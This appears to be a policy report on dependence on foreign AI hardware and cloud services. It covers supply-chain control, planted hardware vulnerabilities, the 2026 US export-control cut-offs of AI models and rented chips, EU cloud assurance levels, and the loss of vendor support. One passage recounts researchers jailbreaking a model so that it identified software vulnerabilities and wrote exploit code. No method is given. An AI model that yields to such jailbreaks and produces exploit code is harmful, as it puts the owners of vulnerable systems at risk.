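# Dependence on foreign AI hardware: cut-off, planted vulnerabilities and verification

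## Who controls the parts of an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a building that holds thousands of accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of AI models, and the networks, power supply and cooling they need. Developers use this computing power, or compute, to train and run models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the compute behind the most advanced models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and almost every other state reaches those models through foreign cloud services. A government outside China that builds its own data centre will usually fill it with accelerators designed by an American company and made in a Taiwanese factory.

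A buyer (any state, company or laboratory that relies on such hardware) therefore has to consider that whoever supplies or holds it might stop the machines working, plant a flaw in them, or change what the models on them do. What each party could do depends on when it handles the chip and whether it keeps a connection to the chip afterwards.

### From design to operation

An accelerator's vendor designs it, sells it and signs its firmware, the low-level software stored on the device that starts and controls it. A modern accelerator will normally load only firmware that carries the vendor's digital signature. That check relies on the chip's root of trust, the hardware and secret key on which all its other security claims depend. Nvidia, the American company that leads this market, also writes the drivers and programming tools that developers need. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, it stated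 that more than half of its engineers work on software. A vendor can therefore build something into the circuits when it designs the chip, and it can also change the chip's behaviour years later through an update, provided somebody installs it.

Chip vendors usually have another company fabricate their chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines from ASML of the Netherlands. The factory works from the vendor's finished layout, and someone there could add a hardware Trojan, a deliberate hidden change to the circuits that acts when a trigger occurs. That person would have to build in both the trigger and the Trojan's effects before delivery, because the factory has no contact with the chip afterward.

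The next step is packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory in a single module. A small group of Korean and American firms supplies the memory (*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, 2026), and TSMC is central to the packaging too. Like the factory, each of these firms has a brief opportunity to plant a vulnerability. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rival states that wanted a data centre they could both trust would need to be confident that no company in the supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced one. The paper notes that hardware backdoors need not be a concern in most security work, but they are in this case because states have the skill to plant them.

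Nvidia sells its data-centre products as modules, subsystems or whole racks. Its Blackwell design puts 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator) and 36 general-purpose processors into one liquid-cooled system. Many of its direct customers are server makers, integrators and distributors, who assemble the parts and resell them. A finished server also contains other companies' chips with their own firmware, which further increases the number of firms that could have planted a vulnerability.

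The machine then has to cross a border, and the exporting government can refuse a licence. American export controls on Nvidia chips caused long procurement delays for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, as Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues report in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026). Anyone with access to the machine in transit could tamper with it. The exporter may also want to know later where the chip went, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests making location verification a condition of export. This means checking roughly where a chip is, for example from the delay of a signal.

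The last party in the chain is the operator, the company that runs the data centre and has physical access to the machines. It controls the electricity, the network and the control plane (the administrative software that manages which customers can use which machines). On an ordinary server, it can also read and change what the customer runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor designed to keep code and data private and unaltered, even from the operator. In attestation, the chip signs a statement of its identity and the software it has loaded, which a customer can check remotely. Neither prevents the operator from cutting off the service. In its *Trust & Threat Model*, Nvidia describes a design that hides a model's weights from administrators, storage and support staff in normal operation, but says the operator "stays trusted for availability".

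Of these firms, only the vendor and the operator normally keep a working connection to the chip after delivery. The word "supplier" covers both.

### Four parties and two buyers

The vendor and the operator are both subject to governments, which may be different. One is the host state, the country where the data centre is located. It can give the operator orders and, in the extreme case, send in police to seize the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes chips that wipe their own memory, or even the data they need to start, if an untrusted state seizes them.

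The other is the government whose law binds the vendor or operator because the company is its national. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two principles of international law, the territorial principle, which covers conduct inside a state's borders, and the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own companies abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to answer government requests for data wherever the data is stored. According to an account quoted by the House of Lords Library, the legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

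A legal claim alone does not amount to control. Richardson and colleagues stress that the outcome also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make a similar point about the whole supply chain, which they divide into 137 elements. Swiss companies supply nine of these elements, but only one has production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four have production or operations in Vietnam. They write that neither a supplier's nationality nor the location of production or operations establishes government control by itself.

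The arrangement of the parties matters, as two hypothetical buyers illustrate. One is a ministry that has bought foreign accelerators and runs them in its own building with its own staff. The other is a laboratory that owns no chips and rents compute in a data centre abroad. A real machine that comes close to the first case is the Adastra2 partition in Montpellier, listed in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. French public bodies own and operate Adastra2, but its accelerators come from AMD and the system from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, both American companies.

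| | Ministry that owns chips at home | Laboratory that rents abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Foreign | Foreign, and often without any contract with the laboratory |
| Operator | The ministry itself | A foreign cloud company |
| Host state | Its own | Foreign |
| Government that binds the supplier | The vendor's | The vendor's and the operator's, possibly two different ones |

Many projects fall between these two. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, also in the CNAS index, is in the United Arab Emirates and belongs to an Emirati government department. The American company Oracle operates the cloud, which runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs.

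### Three powers

Cut-off is the withdrawal of chips, services, updates or access from a buyer who relied on them. It can affect AI models as well as hardware. In June 2026, the United States forced the American developer Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026) took this as evidence that sovereign authority determines who has access.

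Planting a vulnerability means putting a flaw into hardware or firmware without the buyer's knowledge, in order to use it later. Manipulating a model means changing how a model on the hardware behaves to benefit someone other than the buyer. An attacker might alter the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers), the instructions it receives, or the arithmetic the hardware performs.

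A single component could provide all of these powers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security circuits that let a chip work only under a valid licence. One of the paper's design goals is to prevent anyone from using those circuits to block legitimate use, leak data or manipulate computations. One power can also enable another. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists the corruption of models among the possible effects of a Trojan in an accelerator, so a planted flaw could be used to manipulate a model. An operator with access to an unprotected machine does not need a Trojan, since it can load a different model.

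A supplier has leverage over a buyer who knows that access could be cut off, even if the supplier never does it. Carrying out the threat often leaves the supplier worse off, because a buyer who has already lost access has little more to lose and good reason to look elsewhere. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that states may have to accept conditions to keep their access, such as limits on technology cooperation with China, security commitments, or buying from approved sources. The paper's example is the United Arab Emirates, which accepted terms of this kind in its AI partnership with the United States. Political scientists use the term weaponised interdependence when a state that controls a hub in a network exploits other states' need for it. Lehdonvirta (2025) applies the idea to American and Chinese cloud data centres.

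A planted flaw is valuable only while it stays hidden. Whoever planted it can hardly use it to bargain, because revealing it would prompt the buyer to remove it or unplug the machine. It is therefore better suited to espionage, or to sabotage in a crisis. Cut-offs happen in public and leave a record, but failing to find a planted flaw is only weak evidence that none exists, because a well-hidden one would escape detection. However, a buyer who merely believes that its chips contain an off-switch may behave as cautiously as one who knows.

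### How much compute is under foreign control

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, examines control at three levels, which give different answers: how much AI compute is located on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the accelerators. The paper covers nine American, Chinese and European public cloud providers, which together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. It records which accelerators each provider offers in each of its cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres).

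ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators. Those 132 were spread over 33 countries, 24 of them with hardware good enough for training. The United States, China and the European Union host similar numbers, with 26, 22 and 27 regions respectively. However, American companies run 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. So at least 61 of the American-run regions must be outside the United States, and American or Chinese companies must run at least 21 of the 27 in the European Union. Chip supply is even more concentrated, because most of the accelerators are Nvidia's and Taiwan makes the vast majority of them.

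According to the Oxford census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have sovereignty, if that means having data centres at home under domestic owners. The census leaves out smaller local providers, and therefore some domestic capacity, and would not include a ministry's private machine. It also counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred accelerators weighs as much as one with a hundred thousand. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges this limit for the method in general.

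Richardson and colleagues tried to measure size by the value of projects. They searched 193 countries, using an AI search tool to find sources and checking every entry by hand. They found 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. Data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024, and the results were first posted in July 2025. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the value, and 56 per cent of the value among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent of the value, and confirmed domestic operators (excluding Chinese firms in China) 11 per cent. The researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 36 per cent, which is a major limitation. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of value rises to about 75 per cent.

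From this they estimate that American jurisdiction might reach about 76 per cent of the world's compute capacity. An outside estimate places 54 per cent of that capacity inside the United States, and American companies operate 48 per cent of the rest, which gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48). The result is rough because the 54 per cent comes from a survey of hyperscale (very large) data centres, while the 48 per cent comes from a sample of announced investments of all sizes, some of them never built. Thin reporting from China probably makes the estimate too high. Unidentified operators may make it too low, since using 75 per cent instead of 48 gives more than 88 per cent. The finding about vendors looks more solid, as the design was American in every AI project whose GPUs the researchers could identify.

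The CNAS index assesses the independence of projects that governments describe as serving national interests. It appeared in April 2026, and its current version, with data to June 2026, covers 185 projects. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Nvidia supplies GPUs to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The true share is probably higher, since some entries do not specify their accelerators.

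The proportion of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April, though such projects can still depend on foreign hardware. The index lists only South Korean partners for A.X K1, a language model that SK Telecom built for South Korea's sovereign AI programme, but SK Telecom trained it on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia GPUs.

### Why a domestic data centre moves the dependence

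A country can host AI data centres without controlling them. Britain hosts around 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over around 0.1 per cent, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through their control planes. The engineer Amro Awad told Parliament that servers in Britain could become unusable if these companies or their governments restricted access.

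Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" products. In some, the American provider runs the whole service but the customer holds the encryption keys. In others, a local company runs the service. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues sensibly read that promise as an admission that the companies could be subject to such an order.

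A government can go further and operate its own data centre, as the ministry does. It then no longer depends on a foreign host state or a foreign control plane, but it still depends on the vendor, whose circuits it cannot easily inspect and whose signature its firmware needs. CNAS says that building national data centres to escape American cloud platforms "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". Nvidia has benefited from this shift. By June 2026 it had led or supported the building of what it calls AI factories, complete computing installations for AI work, in 25 countries.

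Owning its chips gives the ministry some protection against being cut off. A cloud operator can end the laboratory's access by changing an account, but the ministry's chips sit in a locked room and run without the vendor's permission unless somebody has designed them to need it. Owning the chips also makes it harder to change vendors. If the laboratory distrusts its cloud company, it can move its model and data to another, at some expense and with some rewriting of software. The ministry has spent its budget on one vendor's machines, and would have to buy the most expensive part of the data centre again if it came to distrust that vendor.

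## Cut-off by government order or by the operator

An operator can easily cut off a customer's access to a rented machine. Every request passes through the operator's control plane, so once an employee marks the account there as suspended, the next request fails. Nobody has to touch the chips, which can be serving another customer within minutes. The operator may be acting on a government's order, at a government's request or by its own decision, and the buyer's possible defences differ in each case.

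### From a legal power to a disabled account

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes the two main routes to a cut-off under American law, sanctions and export controls. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury can designate a person or organisation, which bars American companies from doing business with them. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can restrict American technology by recipient, destination, use or category of user, including nationality.

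These laws normally prohibit an operator from continuing to serve certain customers, rather than ordering it to switch anything off, and the operator has to work out which accounts the prohibition covers. An operator that cannot separate the forbidden customers from the permitted ones will tend to cut off both, because serving a forbidden customer breaks the law, while cutting off a permitted one usually does not.

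The US Commerce Department can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for exports it could previously make without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department sends these letters fairly regularly to exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Unlike sanctions lists and export rules, the letters are not published, though the department often follows them with a public rule. A licence gives only limited protection, because existing rules let the government revoke it "in whole or in part, without notice".

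Officials decide that there is a threat, the department writes to the supplier, the supplier's lawyers settle the scope of the cut-off, and its engineers disable the accounts. The buyer has no part in this and finds out when the service stops. In June 2026, the shutdown came a few hours after the letter.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

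Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately and required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, Americans included, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

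A cloud account records an email address, a payment method and perhaps a company name. An IP address shows roughly where the user is, but a filter based on location would misclassify a Canadian engineer in Seattle and an American in Toronto. To comply selectively, Anthropic would have needed to check the citizenship of every user, including the staff of every corporate customer, before answering the next request.

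Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but Commerce did not publish its letter or its evidence, so outsiders had little evidence to compare with the company's account.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with officials had "yielded significant progress", according to a letter that Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2026) reported. This second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. For a few days, they could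 again use Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, while Fable 5, the public version, remained unavailable. Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, about nineteen days after it was taken offline.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments Anthropic made in return, as given in Lutnick's letter: to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company fell short. The cut-off therefore gave Washington leverage over the American supplier, while foreign buyers lost the service during a negotiation that they had no part in and that their conduct did not affect.

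Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two ways in which the legal basis was new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had issued advisory opinions to industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Commerce based part of the letter's authority on a provision about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

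### What the shutdown shows about hardware

The June order applied to a model service. No accelerator stopped working, and no customer lost rented compute because of it. The ministry from the previous section would have lost access to Fable 5 that Friday evening if its staff had been using it over the internet. A ministry running a model with downloadable weights on its own chips would have been unaffected, as would the laboratory that rents compute abroad, if it was training and running its own model.

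Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 completely because customers never had a copy and instead sent questions to machines the company controlled. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost access too, and Anthropic had to restore it on those clouds. To stop a chip in the ministry's own building, Washington would need a disabling mechanism already inside it, or would have to withhold updates and spare parts and wait for the chip to stop working.

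Rented chips are closer to the model service, and the legal reasoning of the June letter would probably apply to them too. If remote use of a model counts as an export, remote use of an accelerator probably does as well. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce authority over remote access, and the law firm Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department did not yet have it. The firm says the letter could also be read more narrowly, as a response to what these two models could produce and not a claim of power over AI services in general.

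The episode is good evidence that an American administration will cut off allies and rivals together, within hours and without warning, when it believes the danger is serious. It is much weaker evidence about hardware. An order against rented compute would affect companies with far more customers and money at stake. The government's stated worry in June was also about what one product could do, and a general-purpose chip raises no obvious equivalent worry.

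### Sanctions, requests and a company's own choice

After the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. Khan then reportedly lost access to an email account hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court itself had decided to disconnect him. According to Chavez, the company later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

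If that reporting is right, a sanction against one man became a threat to the whole institution, which then cut the connection itself. Such indirect pressure is hard to trace, because the government can say it sanctioned only an individual, the company can say it suspended nobody, and the buyer appears to have cut itself off.

The threat of a cut-off may be enough to force a company to close. In February 2026, the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The next day, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in trouble, so the proposal may only have hastened its closure. Still, it apparently could not survive losing its accounts at American banks, even though it was a Swiss company under Swiss regulation.

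SpaceX, an American company, limited how Ukraine could use its Starlink satellite internet service. It needed no order from Washington, because it controlled the network and set the terms. Contracts help against a cut-off by the operator, because a court can hold a company to its promises unless a law compels the company to break them. A right to leave and the technical means to switch also help if another supplier exists.

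Some cases are harder to classify as either a government order or the operator's own decision. In the week that Commerce relaxed the June order, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not "quite" optimal. A foreign buyer waiting for such a model has no order to challenge and probably no contract to enforce.

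### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Five months later, on 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, brought into force a rule against Chinese companies renting advanced American accelerators in third countries. Companies that could not import the accelerators had been renting them there instead. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

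The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced accelerators if the exporter or other party making the transfer knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 of them. The threshold applies to the combined total for data centres that work together as one system.

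An operator that already serves Chinese companies on this scale has 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to most operators, because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips soon loses its customers. The operator will cut off its Chinese tenant if it decides that its own supply of chips matters more.

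This rule is more careful than the June order. Commerce published it, invited comments for 60 days and gave operators time to adjust. The rule also classifies customers by headquarters and ownership, which operators can check in company registers, although shell companies can hide them. The registers do not list each user's nationality. According to the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

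The US government had earlier treated chips already in place more leniently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the existing licence requirement for shipping chips to Chinese-headquartered companies applied wherever in the world those companies were. But the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) noted that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips.

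The rule also affects buyers with no connection to China. Citing the risk of diversion, the US government now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the transaction. A Thai ministry that wants its own accelerators therefore needs US permission. It is easier for the ministry to rent from an American cloud company building in Thailand, which doesn't need that permission, but the ministry's account could then be suspended.

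### The host state, and attacks on the site

The host state can cut off a tenant even without control over the vendor or the operator's parent company. It can order local staff to disconnect the tenant, have the power company stop supply, or send police into the building. A foreign laboratory would then lose its access regardless of its contract. The host state would also gain working machines, because it could wipe the servers, install its own software and run the accelerators until they wore out, unless the chips had the kind of protection against seizure mentioned in the previous section. The main deterrents are that a government that seizes one data centre will find it hard to attract another, and that the vendor's government would probably stop further shipments.

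Someone outside the host state can also destroy the site. In 2026, strikes hit facilities in the Middle East belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest American cloud company. Such an attack requires no licence, letter or decision by the supplier, and no contractual pledge protects against it. The defence is to keep copies of data and models far enough away that one attack cannot reach them all, and to reserve compute at the backup locations to run them.

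That defence conflicts with the common idea that sovereignty means keeping data and servers inside the country. A small state that keeps every server and backup within its borders is protected from foreign courts, but the same missiles can reach all of them. This is less of a problem for a large territory. The European Union's proposed rules, discussed below, would keep public-sector data and its backups inside the Union, where sites could still be more than a thousand kilometres apart.

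### Sovereign clouds and code in Switzerland

The sovereign clouds that American companies sell differ in how much of the service would survive a cut-off order from the US government. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has separate governance and employs only EU residents, and it is gradually moving to EU citizens. Google's range includes clouds run by local partners and a version that can be fully air-gapped (disconnected from outside networks). Microsoft has promised encryption keys that only the customer holds and European oversight of its operations.

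Encryption keys stop the operator from handing over readable data, but they don't keep the service running. Local staff and separate governance make a cut-off slower and more visible, because people in Europe would have to carry it out or let someone else do it. But Amazon still owns its European cloud, and an American order to Amazon applies to what Amazon controls.

The air-gapped version offers more protection against a cut-off. With no outside connection, nobody in the United States can suspend an account, and the system should keep working. The customer would still lose updates, support and, eventually, replacement parts, so the service would decline gradually instead of stopping at once. An air-gapped customer also gives up much of what makes a public cloud attractive, such as the ability to rent thousands more chips for a week.

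Microsoft has also committed to keeping a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. This is a form of escrow, in which someone holds an asset and releases it when an agreed event occurs. Without the code, nobody else could maintain the system for long. But the partners would also need engineers who already know how to build and operate a very large cloud, data centres to run it in, and a way to sign their own updates. The code would also not have brought back Fable 5, whose weights belonged to another company.

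The value of the promise to challenge orders in court depends on what happens while the case is pending. An operator that keeps serving a forbidden customer during the lawsuit is breaking the law, so in practice it will disconnect the customer first and contest the order afterwards, unless a judge suspends the order very quickly. Anthropic complied on the day it received its letter and said publicly that it disagreed. Chavez concludes that corporate safeguards can delay a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to contest it, but cannot prevent it. That seems right for every product that keeps an American company in control, but too pessimistic about an air-gapped system, which can at least keep running through a dispute as short as the one in June.

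### The EU's four assurance levels

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, the European Commission proposed its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which addresses the risk of a cut-off by considering who owns the operator. According to the act's opening memorandum, three non-European companies hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and the share of European providers fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. The memorandum warns of foreign laws that compel access to data and of "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" that interrupt service. Member states would have to assess which public services face these risks and buy cloud services at a matching level of assurance.

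The criteria for the four levels are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). All four require the provider to be established in the Union and to have its infrastructure there, although at level 1 a public body can agree to infrastructure elsewhere.

| Level | Provider under foreign control | Staff | Software from foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, if its home state does not demand early reports of software vulnerabilities | No citizenship rule | No rule on who controls it |
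| 2 | Allowed, if it shows that foreign control cannot disrupt service, reach data or impose foreign sanctions | In the Union; citizens if the customer requires it | Allowed, with disruptive remote features blocked, code audits and a migration plan |
| 3 | Excluded, unless the Commission makes an exception | EU citizens | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Excluded | EU citizens | No foreign party may have effective control of its development and maintenance |

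American companies will find level 2 hard to meet. A provider must show measures that prevent its foreign parent from forcing it to apply foreign sanctions, unless European or national law accepts those sanctions. An American parent cannot honestly promise this, because a sanctions order overrides its contracts. Either auditors will accept something less, such as separate management and a continuity plan, or American companies will be limited to level 1 and any exceptions the Commission grants at level 3.

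The annex also leaves hardware out of its criteria. Auditors would check that the servers are in the EU, but not who designed the accelerators in them. Chavez describes level 4, the highest, as full control of the supply chain, but this is true at most of the software, and it is unclear what counts as software. The annex takes its definitions from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which defines software as the part of a system that consists of computer code. If auditors read that literally, it includes a chip's firmware and drivers, and no service running on Nvidia accelerators could reach level 4, because Nvidia controls the development of that code. If they treat firmware as part of the chip, a cloud could receive the highest rating even though an American company decides which updates its machines accept. The Commission deals with hardware in other proposals, including revisions of the Cybersecurity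 Act and the Chips Act.

The act was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Some stakeholders, mostly from outside the Union, call it discriminatory. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso expect it to preserve the status quo, partly because its requirements depend on a legal test of "the preservation of public order" that excludes much of what public bodies do.

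### Whether Washington can bind itself

Chavez thinks ownership rules target the wrong party. The American government can cut off anything that relies on American inputs, so a European-owned cloud that uses American chips, software or models remains exposed. Europe might spend years and billions of euros changing the owner and still depend on Washington's restraint. On this view, only Washington can limit its power, and Europe would do better to negotiate those limits.

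Chavez proposes that the United States promise trusted partners that it will cut them off only for specific causes, such as sanctions evasion, diversion of technology or theft of model weights. It would normally give notice and time to correct the fault, and would name the legal authority it was using so that nobody could present the measure as the company's own decision. Essential public services such as health care would keep running. The United States would first write the promise into individual export deals and later into statute.

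The United States has already made a promise of roughly this kind to the United Arab Emirates. The UAE accepted American security standards, audits and joint oversight, and in return the Trump administration promised it continued access to American chips for as long as it keeps to the terms. After a meeting in spring 2026, officials called the promise "ironclad". Chavez acknowledges that it is neither a law nor a general pledge against cut-off. It covers only the supply of chips to one favoured buyer, and the US government judges whether that buyer has met the conditions. Breaking the promise would embarrass Washington and warn other buyers, which gives the UAE some protection, but a ministry could not enforce it in court.

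The Commission has a good reply, and much of the evidence for it comes from Chavez. A president can easily undo a predecessor's restraints, as Donald Trump did when he revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. A statute would last longer, but Congress has not passed one, and even the rules that Chavez proposes would let the government move faster in an emergency. Ownership rules are among the few measures that Europe can adopt on its own. They also address the fastest form of cut-off. If a European company runs the control plane with its own staff, no American employee can suspend the account, and the US government would have to use Europe's dependence on chips, updates and software, which takes effect more slowly.

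The two remedies mostly protect against different losses. Changing operator removes the laboratory's risk of losing its rented access overnight. European ownership rules add almost nothing for the ministry, because it operates its own machines, but it would benefit from an American assurance about future chips and support, even if that assurance might not last.

The firmest American commitment that Chavez cites concerns GPS, which the United States used to make deliberately less accurate for civilians. It stopped in 2000 but could have resumed at any time. In 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the capability, so a later government that wanted it back would have to design and launch new ones.

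## What happens to installed chips when the supplier stops helping

If the vendor stops dealing with the ministry, the installed accelerators will keep working at first. The ministry loses whatever it would have needed from the vendor later, and some of those losses take years to matter. The timings below are rough estimates for a cluster of a few thousand chips.

| What the vendor withdraws | When the ministry notices | What it can do alone |
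|---|---|---|
| Software licences with an end date | On that date | Run without the licensed features |
| Repairs and engineers' advice | At the first fault its staff cannot fix, probably within weeks | Train staff, pay independent repairers |
| Replacement parts | When its spares run out, often within a year | Stockpile, strip broken servers |
| Security patches | When somebody finds a serious vulnerability | Keep the machines off outside networks |
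| Driver and firmware updates | When a bug needs fixing, or a new model or tool requires an update | Stay with older software |
| New generations of chips | At its next planned purchase | Buy from someone else |

The ministry can often work around an expired licence or a missing part, but it cannot run its own firmware on a chip that accepts only firmware signed by the vendor. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs in which a firmware bug put some solid-state drives into read-only mode. An owner without access to corrected firmware would have to replace such drives, and new ones of the same model could have the same bug.

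Vendor help matters most while a chip is new. When South Korean teams began training the Solar Open model on Nvidia's B200s in 2025, some programs failed to compile because a programming tool did not yet support the latest version of Nvidia's software. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean office, shared one monitoring system for the training cluster. A buyer cut off at this stage would have to deal with early bugs without help from the people who know the chip best.

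Without security patches, the machines keep running but are easier to break into. The danger is greater for a ministry that rents spare capacity to outsiders than for one that lets only its own staff use the machines. A vendor could also revoke the certificates used for attestation, but the chips would still run.

### Russia and Huawei

Nvidia stopped selling all its products to Russia in 2022, as Tom's Hardware reported. Russian companies kept the cards they had, but Nvidia also stopped selling and renewing licences for Grid, software that divides a server's graphics cards among several users. According to Andreikovets, in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*, a server with two cards could host eight cloud gaming players with the licence but only two without it, a loss of three-quarters of its capacity even though the cards still worked. An AI developer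 that gives whole chips to one job needs such software less, but any buyer should find out before signing a contract which of its programs will stop working on a fixed date.

Drivers seem harder to withhold. On 23 October 2024, people in Russia and Belarus could not download drivers for GeForce, Nvidia's consumer cards. Volokita (2024), in *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia*, reported that users could get round the block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. Access returned the next day, and www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024) attributed the failure to a presumed technical error. Intel did block driver downloads in Russia after the 2022 sanctions, but Alcorn (2023), in *Russia*, cites Russian media reports that it had quietly restored them by January 2023. These cases all involve software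 on public websites. A vendor that releases data-centre firmware only to registered customers could refuse one of them much more easily.

A cut-off further up the supply chain can also threaten support for installed equipment. In May 2019, the United States barred American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, unless they had a licence. Huawei's customers risked losing updates because Huawei needed American software to produce them. The Commerce Department therefore issued a temporary general licence for maintaining existing networks and supporting existing handsets, and in August extended it by 90 days (*Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License*, 2019). The licence allowed bug fixes and patches, but not software that added new functions, according to Cooley's *Commerce Department Extends Huawei Reprieve, Adds 46 Affiliates*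 (2019).

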